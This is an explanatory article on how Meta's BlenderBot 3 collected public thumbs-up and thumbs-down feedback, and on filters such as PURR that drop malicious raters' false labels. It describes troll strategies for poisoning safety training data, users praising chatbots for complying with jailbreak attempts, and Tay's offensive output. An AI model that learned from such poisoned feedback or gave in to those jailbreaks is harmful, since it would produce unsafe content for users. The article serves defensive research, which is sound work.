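# Learning from helpful users and ignoring trolls: Meta's BlenderBot 3 feedback research

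## The public chatbot and what its users sent

BlenderBot 3 is a chatbot that Meta AI, the research arm of Facebook's parent company, opened to the American public in August 2022. Users could mark its replies as good or bad, and Meta planned to train later versions on those marks. The weakness of this plan is that people who want to make the next version worse can also rate replies. In a companion paper, Da Ju, Jing Xu, Y-Lan Boureau and Jason Weston studied how a model can learn from helpful users (helpers) while ignoring malicious or careless ones (trolls).

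Until then, researchers had mostly trained chatbots on conversations with crowdworkers, people paid online to chat with a model or judge its messages. Crowdworkers cost money and tend to talk about whatever the researchers assign. Organic users, members of the public who use the chatbot by choice, bring their own subjects and give their opinions for free. The follow-up study, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), trained a new version on the collected data. It starts from the view that the best training material comes from real use or something close to it, but acknowledges that unpaid users may not care enough to give useful feedback and that some turn up to be abusive.

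Microsoft's chatbot Tay was a known warning. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut it down 16 hours later, after it began posting inflammatory and offensive tweets. Tay based its replies on its exchanges with Twitter users, and Microsoft blamed trolls who had attacked it.

How bad feedback does its damage depends on how these systems learn. A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and then fine-tune it, which means that they continue the training on a much smaller collection of examples of the behaviour they want. Meta built BlenderBot 3 this way, by fine-tuning its own language model OPT-175B on dialogues. (The 175 billion in the name counts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.)

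A classifier has the narrower job of sorting messages into categories, such as safe or unsafe. Developers train it on examples that each come with an answer, called a label. Ordinary training doesn't check whether the labels are true, so a classifier trained on a thousand insults labelled "safe" will tend to let insults through. A user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down is also a label, given by someone the developers don't know.

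### The website

Meta opened the site on 5 August 2022 to adults in the United States. According to the technology site Input, visitors first had to tick a box to acknowledge that the bot was likely to make untrue or offensive statements, pledge to report them, and agree "not to intentionally trigger the bot" into making more. The terms of use allowed Meta to release conversations for research. Users agreed to leave out personal information, and Meta ran software to strip identifying details. Users could also keep a conversation out of the shared data by using a checkbox on the chat screen.

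Each of the bot's messages had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down next to it. A thumbs-down opened a short menu of reasons, which Meta AI's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), lists as off-topic, nonsensical, rude, spam-like or other. Users could then explain in their own words what had gone wrong, and the bot would try to recover. The 2023 retraining used the thumbs and the menu choices but not the written explanations.

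A safety classifier predicted whether messages from both the user and the chatbot were safe. When it flagged a reply that the language model had drafted, the system replaced the draft with a stock response and tried to change the subject. The chat window also showed the user a separate notice explaining what had happened.

The researchers trained BlenderBot 3 in batches and never updated the model live on the site. They gathered conversations for months, chose a fixed subset to work on, fine-tuned a new version privately, and then released it on the site. The delay let them throw out bad data before any model had trained on it. BlenderBot 3 could also store notes about a user in a long-term memory and draw on them later, which might have looked like learning to the user, but those notes didn't change the model's parameters.

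Most users rated nothing, and a small study of the interface suggests one reason. Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, recruited 40 people in the US, had each of them chat with the bot for 10 to 20 minutes while thinking aloud, and then interviewed them. Rating a message meant interrupting the conversation to think about something else. "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it," one participant said, adding that any evaluating would have to wait until afterwards. Behrooz and colleagues conclude that a more absorbing chatbot may collect less feedback.

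The ratings are inconclusive about this conflict. Half of the participants saw a version with a simple cartoon face, and they found the chat more engaging (3.8 against 3.2 on a five-point scale). They also said they were slightly more willing to give feedback (4.1 against 3.6), though with 20 people in each group that difference could easily be chance. The evidence for the conflict comes mainly from the interviews, which make it seem plausible enough.

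### The first weekend

Within three days of the bot's release, the Fortune article *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) had collected troubling replies that users had posted on Twitter, several of them from the Wall Street Journal reporter Jeff Horwitz. One screenshot showed a reply in which Donald Trump was still president. Another reply described Jews as "overrepresented among America's super rich". A day later, *It is painful to see some of these offensive responses* (Meyer, 2022) added stranger examples, including replies in which the bot was a Christian and a plumber, and contradictory descriptions of Mark Zuckerberg, from "a good businessman" to "too creepy and manipulative".

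Meta's launch-day statement for general readers, *BlenderBot 3*, had warned that the bot could still make rude or offensive comments and gave this as the reason for collecting feedback. Joelle Pineau, who ran fundamental AI research at Meta, replied to the critics on 8 August. She called the offensive responses painful to see and defended public demos as the way to build robust systems. By then the site had gathered 70,000 conversations, and users had flagged 0.11% of the bot's responses as inappropriate.

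Meyer found the defence mostly fair and noted how much attitudes had changed since Microsoft pulled Tay. His main complaint was that a chatbot only Americans can talk to will pick up American preoccupations.

Pineau's 0.11% counts only complaints, and few users complained. The launch announcement had reported that 0.16% of replies were flagged as rude or inappropriate, a figure that presumably came from earlier testing, since the announcement was published the day the site opened. The complaint rate was therefore lower over the weekend when the screenshots were circulating. When Xu and colleagues later paid crowdworkers to read a sample of the bot's messages, the crowdworkers found 1.1% of them inappropriate, roughly ten times the share that users had flagged over the same months. That rate is still low, but it amounts to about 30,000 messages across the data the team analysed.

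Meta kept the site running through the controversy and was still collecting conversations after 17 November 2022. The team later tested the retrained model, BlenderBot 3x, on visitors to the same public demo and reported the results in June 2023.

### Who was talking

Meta eventually released more than 353,000 conversations, with over 155,000 pieces of feedback, from people who agreed to share them. Xu and colleagues analyzed the 227,637 of these conversations held between launch and 17 November 2022. Those conversations contain about 5.2 million messages, an average of 23 each.

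About 31% of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 19% of conversations contain one. But users rated few of the bot's messages, liking about 2.3% and disliking about 2.2%. They mostly disliked messages for being nonsensical or off-topic.

To assess the quality of the conversations, the team had three crowdworkers judge each of about 13,000 messages and took the majority view. The crowdworkers judged 83.1% of the bot's messages good, compared with 66.3% of the human messages.

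Crowdworkers most often faulted the human messages for ignoring what the bot had just written (10.7% of them). Inappropriate content came close behind, at 10.3%. Ignoring the bot is reasonable when trying out a chatbot, so it would be a little unfair to conclude that the bot was better at conversation than the humans. The faults are still a problem for training, because an easy way to improve a chatbot is to have it imitate the human side of its conversations, and a third of the human messages were unsuitable for this.

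The bad messages were also unevenly spread across conversations. Xu and colleagues called a conversation "adversarial" if the site's own safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and "standard" otherwise. Crowdworkers judged 75.4% of the human messages good in standard conversations and 45.5% in adversarial ones. The share of good messages from the bot fell less, from 85.5% to 77.2%, although its rate of inappropriate messages rose about fourfold, from 0.59% to 2.4%.

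According to the paper's introduction, around 30% of participants were adversarial. The tables count conversations rather than people, and the adversarial share depends on the cut-off used. At the 5% cut-off, 60,128 conversations, or about 26%, count as adversarial. The share rises to 42% at a 2% cut-off and 47% at 1%.

The jump occurs because a single flagged message in a conversation of 23 messages makes up 4.3% of the total, which is below the 5% cut-off but above the 2% one. Under the 2% rule, one flagged message is enough to label any conversation shorter than 50 messages "adversarial", and under the 1% rule, any shorter than 100. The two lower cut-offs therefore catch almost any conversation with a flagged message, and longer conversations are more likely to contain one. The average length of an adversarial conversation rises from 25 messages at the 5% cut-off to 31 at the 1% cut-off,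 while the average for standard conversations falls from 22 to under 16.

Xu and colleagues call the split relatively arbitrary. The groups do differ, since the human messages in the adversarial group are far worse at all three cut-offs, but the data can't establish what percentage of BlenderBot's users were trolls. The label covers people who sent streams of abuse, people who tested the bot's limits once or twice, and probably some whom the classifier mislabeled.

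### How far the ratings could be trusted

Users may rate the bot's replies honestly or dishonestly whether their own messages are polite or foul, so the team checked the ratings separately. It asked crowdworkers to judge for themselves bot messages that users had already rated.

| User's reaction to the bot's message | Judged good by crowdworkers, all conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
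| Liked | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| No reaction | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Disliked: other reason | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |
| Disliked: nonsensical | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Disliked: inappropriate | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Disliked: off-topic | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |

Users' ratings help predict whether crowdworkers will approve of a message, and a thumbs-down is more informative than a thumbs-up. Crowdworkers approved of messages with a thumbs-up only seven percentage points more often than unrated ones, because most of the bot's messages were acceptable anyway. They approved of messages that users called off-topic less than half as often as unrated ones.

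Crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with 45.8% of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate. A developer who trusted every such flag would teach the model to avoid many harmless replies. Many of these flags may have been sincere, since people disagree about what is rude, especially when the subject is politics. Xu and colleagues interpret the high disagreement across all the dislike categories as a sign that messages in a conversation are hard for anyone to judge.

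Surprisingly, hostile users tended to like the bot's better messages. In adversarial conversations, 80.9% of the messages users liked were good, compared with 76.6% of those they didn't rate, and the messages they disliked were worse than the unrated ones. If hostile users had rated dishonestly on a large scale, the messages they liked should have been worse than the unrated ones. The researchers concluded that much of the feedback was genuine even in adversarial conversations. Hostile users also reacted to only about 3% of the bot's messages, compared with 5% for other users, so their share of the ratings was smaller than their share of the conversation.

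However, that conclusion is about averages. A few hundred people who inverted every rating would hardly show in a table like this one, and someone who wrote politely but rated dishonestly would be counted in the standard column. Finding such people requires looking at each user's behavior across many messages, as some of the filters in the companion paper are meant to do.

The amount of hostility can also change over time, so a filter tuned to one month's users could face a very different mix the next. Before the launch, Meta ran a small trial with users recruited through advertisements. Xu and colleagues report that the trial had far fewer adversarial conversations, that the safety classifier fired less often, and that people talked much less about divisive politics or Meta. After the press coverage, many conversations turned to those subjects, including Meta's chief executive. The paper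 gives no figures for the trial, and people who click on an advertisement may differ from people drawn by a scandal in ways other than hostility. Xu and colleagues also describe a similar contrast with LIGHT, an earlier text game in which users earned a score for playing a character well and most of them behaved.

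## How the filters decide whom to trust

A filter for bad feedback has to work without the correct labels, since developers who already knew which messages were safe wouldn't need users to label them. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, use a user's other messages as evidence about each one. Their central idea is that trolls tend to reoffend. If a user's last nine labels look false, the tenth is probably false too, even if it looks plausible on its own.

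Earlier researchers mostly treated wrong labels as random mistakes or the result of confusing examples, and did not consider who had supplied them. Their filters were example-based, meaning that they judge each labelled message on its own. A user-based filter also weighs the other messages from the same user. Ju and colleagues compared three filters of each type.

### Repeat offenders

Meta AI's technical report on BlenderBot 3 gives the idea some support. Early users who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more, though the report includes no figures. *The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025) found a similar pattern on the programming site GitHub, where developers who had often written toxic comments were significantly more likely to write another.

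Reddit offers better evidence that a person's record helps in judging a single message. Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, ran 18 months of comments through an automatic toxicity classifier, which gives scores from 0 to 1. They called an account abusive if it had ever posted a comment scoring above 0.9, and then checked samples by hand. Of the comments scoring above 0.8, 72% of those from abusive accounts really were toxic, against 29% of those from other accounts. The same score meant quite different things depending on who had written the comment. (Only abusive accounts could have comments above 0.9, by definition, but those were about an eighth of the total, too few to explain the gap.)

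A user's record is less helpful for people who misbehave rarely, and there are many of them. Kumar and colleagues found that 71% of abusive accounts had posted only a handful of toxic comments, and that these accounts wrote 71% of all toxic comments. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) estimated that almost 80% of personal attacks on Wikipedia in 2015 came from users who made fewer than five that year, while 34 users made almost 9% of the attacks.

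These studies also concern people who write toxic messages, which is different from giving false labels. Many of BlenderBot's hostile users don't seem to have given false labels. People who do so plausibly do it repeatedly, but Ju and colleagues built this behavior into their simulated trolls rather than measuring it in real ones.

### A second opinion on each label

To count a user's false labels, a developer needs a second set of labels to compare them with. Ju and colleagues generate it from the users' own labels through cross-validation. They split the training data into k parts, or folds, and train k classifiers, each on all the folds but one. Each classifier then predicts the labels in the fold it wasn't trained on, so every message has two labels, one from the user and one from a classifier trained without the user's label. The instructions they published with their code use three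 folds.

Holding the fold back matters because a classifier can memorise the labels in its training data, including false ones. For a message outside that data, it has to rely on how people labelled similar messages. If most people labelled similar insults unsafe, the classifier will predict "unsafe", and one user's "safe" label will conflict with that prediction. The procedure works a bit like a vote, so honest labels need to outnumber false ones.

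Users also label the validation set, the examples developers set aside to decide when to stop training, so some of its labels may be false. Ju and colleagues therefore clean the training set first, by cross-validation. They then train a classifier on the cleaned training set and use that classifier to clean the validation set. Finally, they train the final classifier with both cleaned sets.

The basic procedure long predates BlenderBot 3. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999), Brodley and Friedl used it to remove suspect examples from five datasets and found that this significantly improved accuracy when up to 30% of the labels were wrong.

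When several people have labelled the same item, developers can compare their labels directly. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the right answers and each annotator's reliability together. The method uses provisional answers to estimate how often each annotator errs and in which direction, uses those error rates to improve the answers, and repeats until the estimates settle. It also draws on a person's whole record, but it needs overlapping labels, which BlenderBot feedback usually lacked because each user rated replies in a conversation that no other user was part of. The methods of Ju and colleagues use the classifier in place of other annotators.

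### Judging one message at a time

The simplest way to handle a disagreement between the user's label and the classifier's prediction is to reverse the label, which is called **per-example flipping**. The advantage is that it keeps all the data. Since there are only two possible labels, reversing a false one gives the true one, so a troll's lie becomes a useful example. But if the user was right and the classifier wrong, flipping turns a true label into a false one.

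**Per-example removal** deletes the message instead of flipping its label. A mistaken deletion loses a good example, while a mistaken flip also adds a bad one. Removal shrinks the training set, which matters most when data are scarce.

In later work on a related problem, Yeh and Li's *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, in which people choose the better of two replies. Removing doubtful examples generally produced better models than flipping their labels. In one test on safety data, an example counted as doubtful when most of a panel of six automatic judges disagreed with its label. A separate judge gave the model trained on the original data an average score of 6.3. Removing the doubtful examples raised the score to 8.5, and flipping their labels lowered it to 3.2.

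Yeh and Li point out that flipping a label only helps when someone chose the wrong reply. It can't help if both replies are harmful, or if the request was too vague to answer well. This limit applies only partly to safety labels, since a message wrongly labelled safe does have a correct label, but the risk of reversing correct labels applies fully.

**Soft bootstrapping** is the third example-based method, and it neither removes nor flips anything. Ju and colleagues took it from Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*. It changes the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. For each message the loss is:

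L = −Σₖ [β·tₖ + (1 − β)·qₖ] · log qₖ

The sum runs over the possible labels, here safe and unsafe. The value tₖ is 1 for the label the user chose and 0 for the other, and qₖ is the probability the model currently gives to label k. (Both papers print the formula without the minus sign, but minimising that version would push the model away from the users' labels.)

The setting β, between 0 and 1, controls how much the user's label counts. At β = 1, the training target is the user's label, as in ordinary training. At lower values, the target blends that label with the model's own prediction. Suppose a user labels a message safe, but the model gives a 90% probability that it is unsafe. In ordinary training, the target probability for "unsafe" is 0. With β = 0.95, the value that worked best when Reed and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, it rises to 0.045. With β = 0.5, it rises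 to 0.45, leaving 0.55 for "safe".

Soft bootstrapping doesn't require splitting the data into folds or discarding any of it, and wrongly doubting a correct label does only a little damage. But a model that learns from its own predictions can become more confident in its errors. Reed and colleagues warn that too much scepticism about the labels could produce "a delusional agent".

### Judging the whole user

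**Per-user removal** uses the same cross-validated predictions as the example-based filters, but calculates the fraction of each user's labels that disagree with them. If that fraction exceeds a threshold θ, the filter deletes everything from that user. Xu and colleagues later chose this method to clean the public's ratings for BlenderBot 3x.

A filter can identify trolls more reliably by counting a user's disagreements with the classifier over many messages than by judging each message alone, even though the classifier is no more accurate. Suppose the classifier is wrong about one message in five, and its errors are independent of each other. A filter that acts on single messages will then throw out a fifth of the honest labels. If the filter instead judges users on ten messages each, with θ set at 0.5, it excludes only those who disagree with the classifier at least six times. An honest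 user has about a 0.6% chance of being excluded, compared with about 81% for a troll who reverses 80% of the labels.

The advantage shrinks when there are fewer messages from each user. With two messages per user, the same rule would catch only 46% of the trolls and would wrongly remove 4% of the honest users. BlenderBot's ratings were closer to this case. Xu and colleagues' figures imply roughly two and a half ratings per conversation among conversations that had any, although some users may have had several conversations.

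Removing all of a troll's data also discards correct labels. If a troll lies 80% of the time, the 20% of labels that are truthful are lost too. The loss could be large on a site like Reddit, where the accounts that Kumar and colleagues classed as abusive wrote a third of all comments, most of them harmless.

**Per-user plus per-example removal** combines two of the filters. It first deletes every user whose disagreements exceed θ, then deletes the messages on which the remaining users disagree with the classifier. Since the second step catches much of what the first lets through, developers can set θ higher and keep more of the part-time trolls' honest labels. The drawback is that the second step also deletes messages that a trusted user labeled correctly and the classifier got wrong.

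### Weighing the message and the record together

**Soft per-user robust removal**, or PURR, does give that benefit. It decides on each message separately, but a good or bad record can tip the decision. The first step is to calculate how far the classifier supports the user's label:

f = y·p + (1 − y)(1 − p)

Here y is 1 if the user labelled the message unsafe and 0 if the user labelled it safe, and p is the predicted probability that the message is unsafe. So f is just the probability that the classifier gives to the user's answer. PURR then mixes this with the average for the user's other messages:

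score = a·f(x) + (1 − a)·(mean f of the user's other messages)

The filter removes the message if its score falls below a cut-off. Developers tune both the cut-off and *a*, which sets how much weight the message gets relative to the record.

For example, the classifier might give a veiled insult a probability of only p = 0.4 of being unsafe. If a troll labels the insult safe, that label scores f = 0.6. If a helper correctly labels a similar insult unsafe, that label scores f = 0.4. A filter that judges each message separately with a cut-off of 0.5 will keep the troll's false label and remove the helper's correct one.

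Suppose the troll's other three messages have f values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and the helper's have 0.9, 0.95 and 0.85. With a = 0.5, the troll's label gets 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.13 = 0.37, and PURR removes it. The helper's gets 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, and PURR keeps it.

The two hard user-based methods start by counting disagreements, which here means values of f below 0.5. The troll has three in four messages and the helper has one in four. With θ also at 0.5, the methods treat the two users as follows:

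| Method | Troll's veiled insult (f = 0.6) | Troll's other three | Helper's veiled insult (f = 0.4) | Helper's other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-example removal | keeps | removes | removes | keeps |
| Per-user removal | removes | removes | keeps | keeps |
| Per-user plus per-example removal | removes | removes | removes | keeps |
| PURR | removes | removes | keeps | keeps |

PURR and per-user removal agree on these eight messages, but they differ when the classifier's prediction is closer to 0 or 1. If the troll had given one label with f = 0.95, which would probably be correct, the label's score would be 0.54 and PURR would keep it. Per-user removal would still delete it with the troll's other labels. If the helper had given a label with f = 0.05, PURR would remove it despite the helper's good record, while per-user removal would keep it.

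There is some doubt about which formula Ju and colleagues used. Later in the paper they write that a = 0 turns PURR into the per-example method, but in the formula above a = 1 does that, and at a = 0 only the user's record counts. Their remark does fit the version in Meta AI's technical report, which adds a times the *sum* of the user's other scores to the message's own score.

A sum grows with the number of messages, so a filter that used one with a fixed cut-off would favour people who write a lot. Using the mean avoids this. With sums, a troll with 20 other messages scoring 0.1 each would get 2.0, more than the 1.8 for a helper with two others scoring 0.9 each.

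### When the model disagrees with an honest user

All the methods except soft bootstrapping treat disagreement with the model as a reason to distrust the user. They reverse or delete the label that disagrees, and the user-based methods also give less trust to the user's other labels. Soft bootstrapping only weakens the label and does not track who gave it.

The assumption most disadvantages people who label difficult messages. A helper who looks for veiled insults and labels them correctly will disagree with a weak classifier more often than one who labels only obvious abuse, even though the difficult labels are the most useful for training it. Brodley and Friedl warned that this kind of filter can't distinguish correct but unusual examples from errors. They added that cross-validation can't reveal a mistake that runs through the whole dataset, since every fold contains it. If enough users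 label veiled insults safe, the classifier will learn to do the same, and the filter will flag honest users as suspicious.

People can also disagree honestly about what is offensive. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on two sets of crowdworkers' answers, one about harmful language and one about the workers' own experiences. The original researchers had already identified the careless workers in both sets. The filters compare workers mainly with each other rather than with a classifier, but they make much the same assumption. The filters often removed people with minority opinions instead of the careless workers. Most of the careless workers were statistically indistinguishable from the rest, and the few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer.

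A user can sometimes agree with a classifier just by repeating the same answer. BlenderBot's messages were so rarely inappropriate that a user who labelled every one safe without reading it would be right about 99% of the time, and no sensible value of θ would filter out that user.

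## How well the filters worked and where they failed

Measuring how well a filter works requires knowing which labels are false. Ju and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, SafetyMix, from messages that crowdworkers had written for an earlier study. Each message came with a label that the researchers treated as correct. They divided the messages among simulated users, some of them trolls, and falsified the trolls' labels.

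### The simulated users

The *dialogue safety* page of ParlAI, Meta's platform for dialogue research, describes the earlier study. In its "build it, break it, fix it" method, people tried to get offensive messages past a classifier, and the researchers then retrained the classifier on those attempts. SafetyMix reuses 30,000 messages from that study. Half are standard and half are adversarial, meaning that the researchers had asked crowdworkers for difficult ones. A tenth of the 30,000 are unsafe.

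Each test has only 200 training messages, about ten per user, and half the users are trolls. The trained classifier then labels 1,000 messages whose correct labels the researchers know. Ju and colleagues defined one kind of helper and six kinds of troll:

| User | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Standard | Correct |
| Standard troll | Standard | A set share reversed |
| Master troll | Adversarial | A set share reversed |
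| Lazy troll | Standard | A set share random |
| Safe troll | Standard and adversarial | All "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Standard and adversarial | All "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | Adversarial, and all unsafe | All "safe" |

The trolls differ a lot in how often their labels are false. If their messages were typical of the pool, one in ten of a safe troll's labels would be false, compared with nine in ten of an unsafe troll's. A gaslight troll's labels are always false.

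SafetyMix has an unrealistically high share of trolls, since Xu and colleagues counted only around 30% of BlenderBot's public users as adversarial. But the benchmark makes the filters' job easier by providing ten labels per user, a longer record than most BlenderBot users left.

### Standard trolls

In the test with standard trolls, the trolls reversed 80% of their labels, so about 40% of all training labels were wrong. Ju and colleagues scored the classifiers by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe messages and the accuracy on unsafe ones. Plain accuracy would be misleading because, if one-tenth of the messages were unsafe, a classifier that called everything safe would have an error rate of only 10%. Its balanced error would be 50%.

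| Method | Error | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 31% | – |
| Per-user removal | 23% | 35% |
| Per-example removal | 19% | 52% |
| PURR | 15% | 70% |
| Per-user plus per-example removal | 12% | 83% |
| Perfect removal | 8% | 100% |

Perfect removal means filtering without mistakes, which is possible only in a simulation. The last column compares each method's improvement with perfect removal's 23-point gain.

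The top two methods use information about both the user and the individual message, so they only partly support Ju and colleagues' conclusion that user-based methods work best. Per-user removal alone did worse than per-example removal, probably because it also discards the trolls' correct labels, and losing those hurts a classifier with only 200 training messages. It also keeps every incorrect label from a troll who stays under the removal threshold.

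With only about 20 users, the three-point difference between PURR and the combined method is weak evidence that one is better than the other. The improvement over no filter is far larger.

Filtering did little harm when there were no trolls. Every label a filter removed in that case was correct, yet the error rose only slightly. A developer who doesn't know how many trolls to expect could reasonably filter as a precaution, at least against trolls of the kind tested.

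### Gaslight trolls

Without a filter, gaslight trolls did less damage than standard trolls, and the error was 21%. But no method lowered that error, and per-user removal raised it to 38%.

The filter removed only false labels (100% precision), and it removed 63% of them (63% recall). If the trolls supplied 100 of the 200 labels, the filter deleted 63 of those and none of the helpers'. The proportion of false labels fell from half to about 27%, but the classifier trained on the cleaner data was much worse.

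Precision and recall rule out the possibility that the filter was discarding honest users' work, but they can't explain this result. They also show that judging a filter by how many trolls it catches is risky, since per-user removal would have looked like a success. Ju and colleagues could see the damage because they had 1,000 correctly labelled messages to test on. A developer with only users' labels might have missed it.

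### Real conversations

Ju and colleagues also tried the filters on 527 messages from 81 conversations with a deployed chatbot. Three people judged each message, and the researchers checked the filters against those judgments. They took the model's prediction for each message from an outside safety classifier instead of using cross-validation.

A filter with a stricter cut-off flags more bad messages but also more good ones, so its recall rises while its precision usually falls. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every possible cut-off. PURR's curve was better than that of the filter that judged each message alone, which agrees with the evidence from Reddit.

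However, this experiment tested the detection of bad messages, not false ratings. The task was also easier in one respect, because the outside classifier, unlike those in SafetyMix, had not learned from the trolls it was checking.

### Praise for harmful answers

Some real users do something similar to gaslighting. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for passing feedback, such as "Great job!", in two large collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. They used an automatic classifier to score the toxicity of 3,000 user messages from each collection: 1,000 that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to criticism and 1,000 chosen at random. In both collections, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others.

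Liu and colleagues read through examples and found that users tended to praise a model for complying with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, and users praised it to encourage it to continue. Liu and colleagues don't give a figure for how common this was.

These users approve unsafe content, as a gaslight troll does, but unlike the simulated trolls they may well be sincere, since they got what they asked for. Their other ratings may also be sensible, in which case any user-based filter would score them well.

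Liu and colleagues also trained two small models to favour replies like those users had praised and avoid replies like those they had criticised. Mistral-7B improved, but Vicuna-7B got worse on WildBench, a set of difficult user requests. Its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 with the WildChat feedback. These scores measure the general quality of the answers, so they can't show whether praise for harmful replies caused the drop.

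The 2025 paper *LLM Hypnosis* found that one ordinary user's ratings can change a model's behaviour for everyone, so bad feedback doesn't have to come from many people to have an effect.

### When most of the labels are false

Cross-validation depends on most labels being correct, and in the standard-troll test 60% were, even with half the users trolling. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023), a direct reply to Ju and colleagues, objects to this dependence and proposes an alternative based on methods for scoring essays. Several users rate each message, and a statistical model of how raters err infers the correct label.

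This method produced accurate labels even when trolls were the majority, as long as they were consistent with each other, because consistently wrong answers can be reversed once they are identified. It did less well when the majority answered at random, since random answers contain no information.

It is hard to know whose answers to reverse. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each rater a trust value, positive for reliable raters, close to zero for random ones and negative for those whose answers should be reversed. Training adjusts these values together with the model's estimate of which behaviour is good. But reversing both the trust values and that estimate would fit the ratings equally well. To choose between the two versions, Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones. In artificial tests where this was true,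 their method chose the right version about 99% of the time.

An honest majority overall is still not enough if people lie selectively. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) considers raters who are truthful about ordinary cases and biased about critical ones. Suppose 70 of 100 people call a veiled insult safe and 30 call it unsafe. The ratings would be the same whether the 70 or the 30 were trolls, and since both groups were honest about everything else, their records don't show which group is lying.

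From this Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that no method can recover the truth from such ratings alone. (Their formal proof has a slip: it keeps the liars' answers the same in both scenarios, which would make the ratings differ. The argument works if the honest and dishonest groups swap roles, as in the paper's introduction.)

The solution is to check some answers independently. In their simulations, Ghasemi and Crowley used occasional checks to learn in which situations to trust each rater. This recovered the truth when 80% of the raters were adversarial, whereas taking the median rating did worse than using no protection.

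Random checks are an inefficient way to learn about rare cases. If developers check 1% of messages and 1% of messages are sensitive, only one message in 10,000 will be both sensitive and checked. Deliberately choosing sensitive messages to check would make more sense, although someone would first have to recognise them.

SafetyMix's gaslight trolls are close to this situation, since helpers send only standard messages and the trolls supply every label on the adversarial ones. Even so, per-user removal found 63% of the false labels. A language model can presumably apply some of what it learns from obvious insults to veiled ones, which the theory doesn't account for. The theory also doesn't explain why the classifier got worse after the filter had found most of the false labels.

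Developers can also get outside information without asking an expert to check individual answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, show users two replies from different models, one of which is known to be better on average. They estimate each user's attentiveness η from how often the user picks the better model:

P(user picks the better model) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user (η = 1) would pick the better model. With μ at 0.74, a user who clicks at random (η = 0) still picks it half the time.

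Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 ratings each. In one comparison with μ at 0.74, a model trained on everyone's ratings beat the original model 60% of the time. Keeping only the most attentive 80% of users raised the win rate to 64%. When both replies came from the same model, the win rate was 59% with or without filtering.

None of the simulated users were malicious, since the formula doesn't allow η to go below zero. Fifty ratings is also far more than most of BlenderBot's users gave.

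### When the user knows better

Trusting the model over the user is a safer bet with a capable model than with a classifier trained on 200 labels. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, start from language models that already follow instructions well, and combine the model's opinion of a label with the annotator's record:

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

In this formula, p is the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's answer, η is the annotator's estimated reliability, and w is the resulting confidence in the label. The method sets η to the average confidence in all of that annotator's labels and keeps updating it during training. If p is 0.3 and η is 0.9, w is about 0.79. If η is 0.5 instead, w is 0.3, the same as p.

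On a dataset with 227 human annotators, this raised the win rate of a Llama 3 model from 39.3% to 44.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could become confident in wrong labels, though they saw no sign of this in their experiments.

Even capable models miss mistakes that users can sometimes spot. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026). They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult requests and had another model insert a mistake in each, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. They then asked models to improve the faulty answers, with or without simulated user feedback explaining the fix. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the mistakes on its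 own and 95.6% with feedback. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 42.7% to 77.9%.

When Gemini fixed a mistake only with feedback, a stronger Gemini model judged the corrected answer against the one that was still wrong, and preferred the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. With feedback from real conversations, this fell to 34%. These results matter more for filtering than the unsurprising finding that feedback helps a model fix its mistakes. The 34% figure is uncertain, though, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on whether an answer to real feedback had fixed the problem.

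Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that feedback may contain information the models lack. If so, a filter that treats disagreement with a model as a sign of a bad user would tend to discard the feedback most useful to the model. This is an inference, since they studied written corrections and tested no filters. The closest they came to a thumbs-down was telling the model only that something was wrong. In a smaller test, this raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 49.2% to 59.5%, about a third of the gain from a full explanation.

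## Retraining the chatbot on its users' feedback

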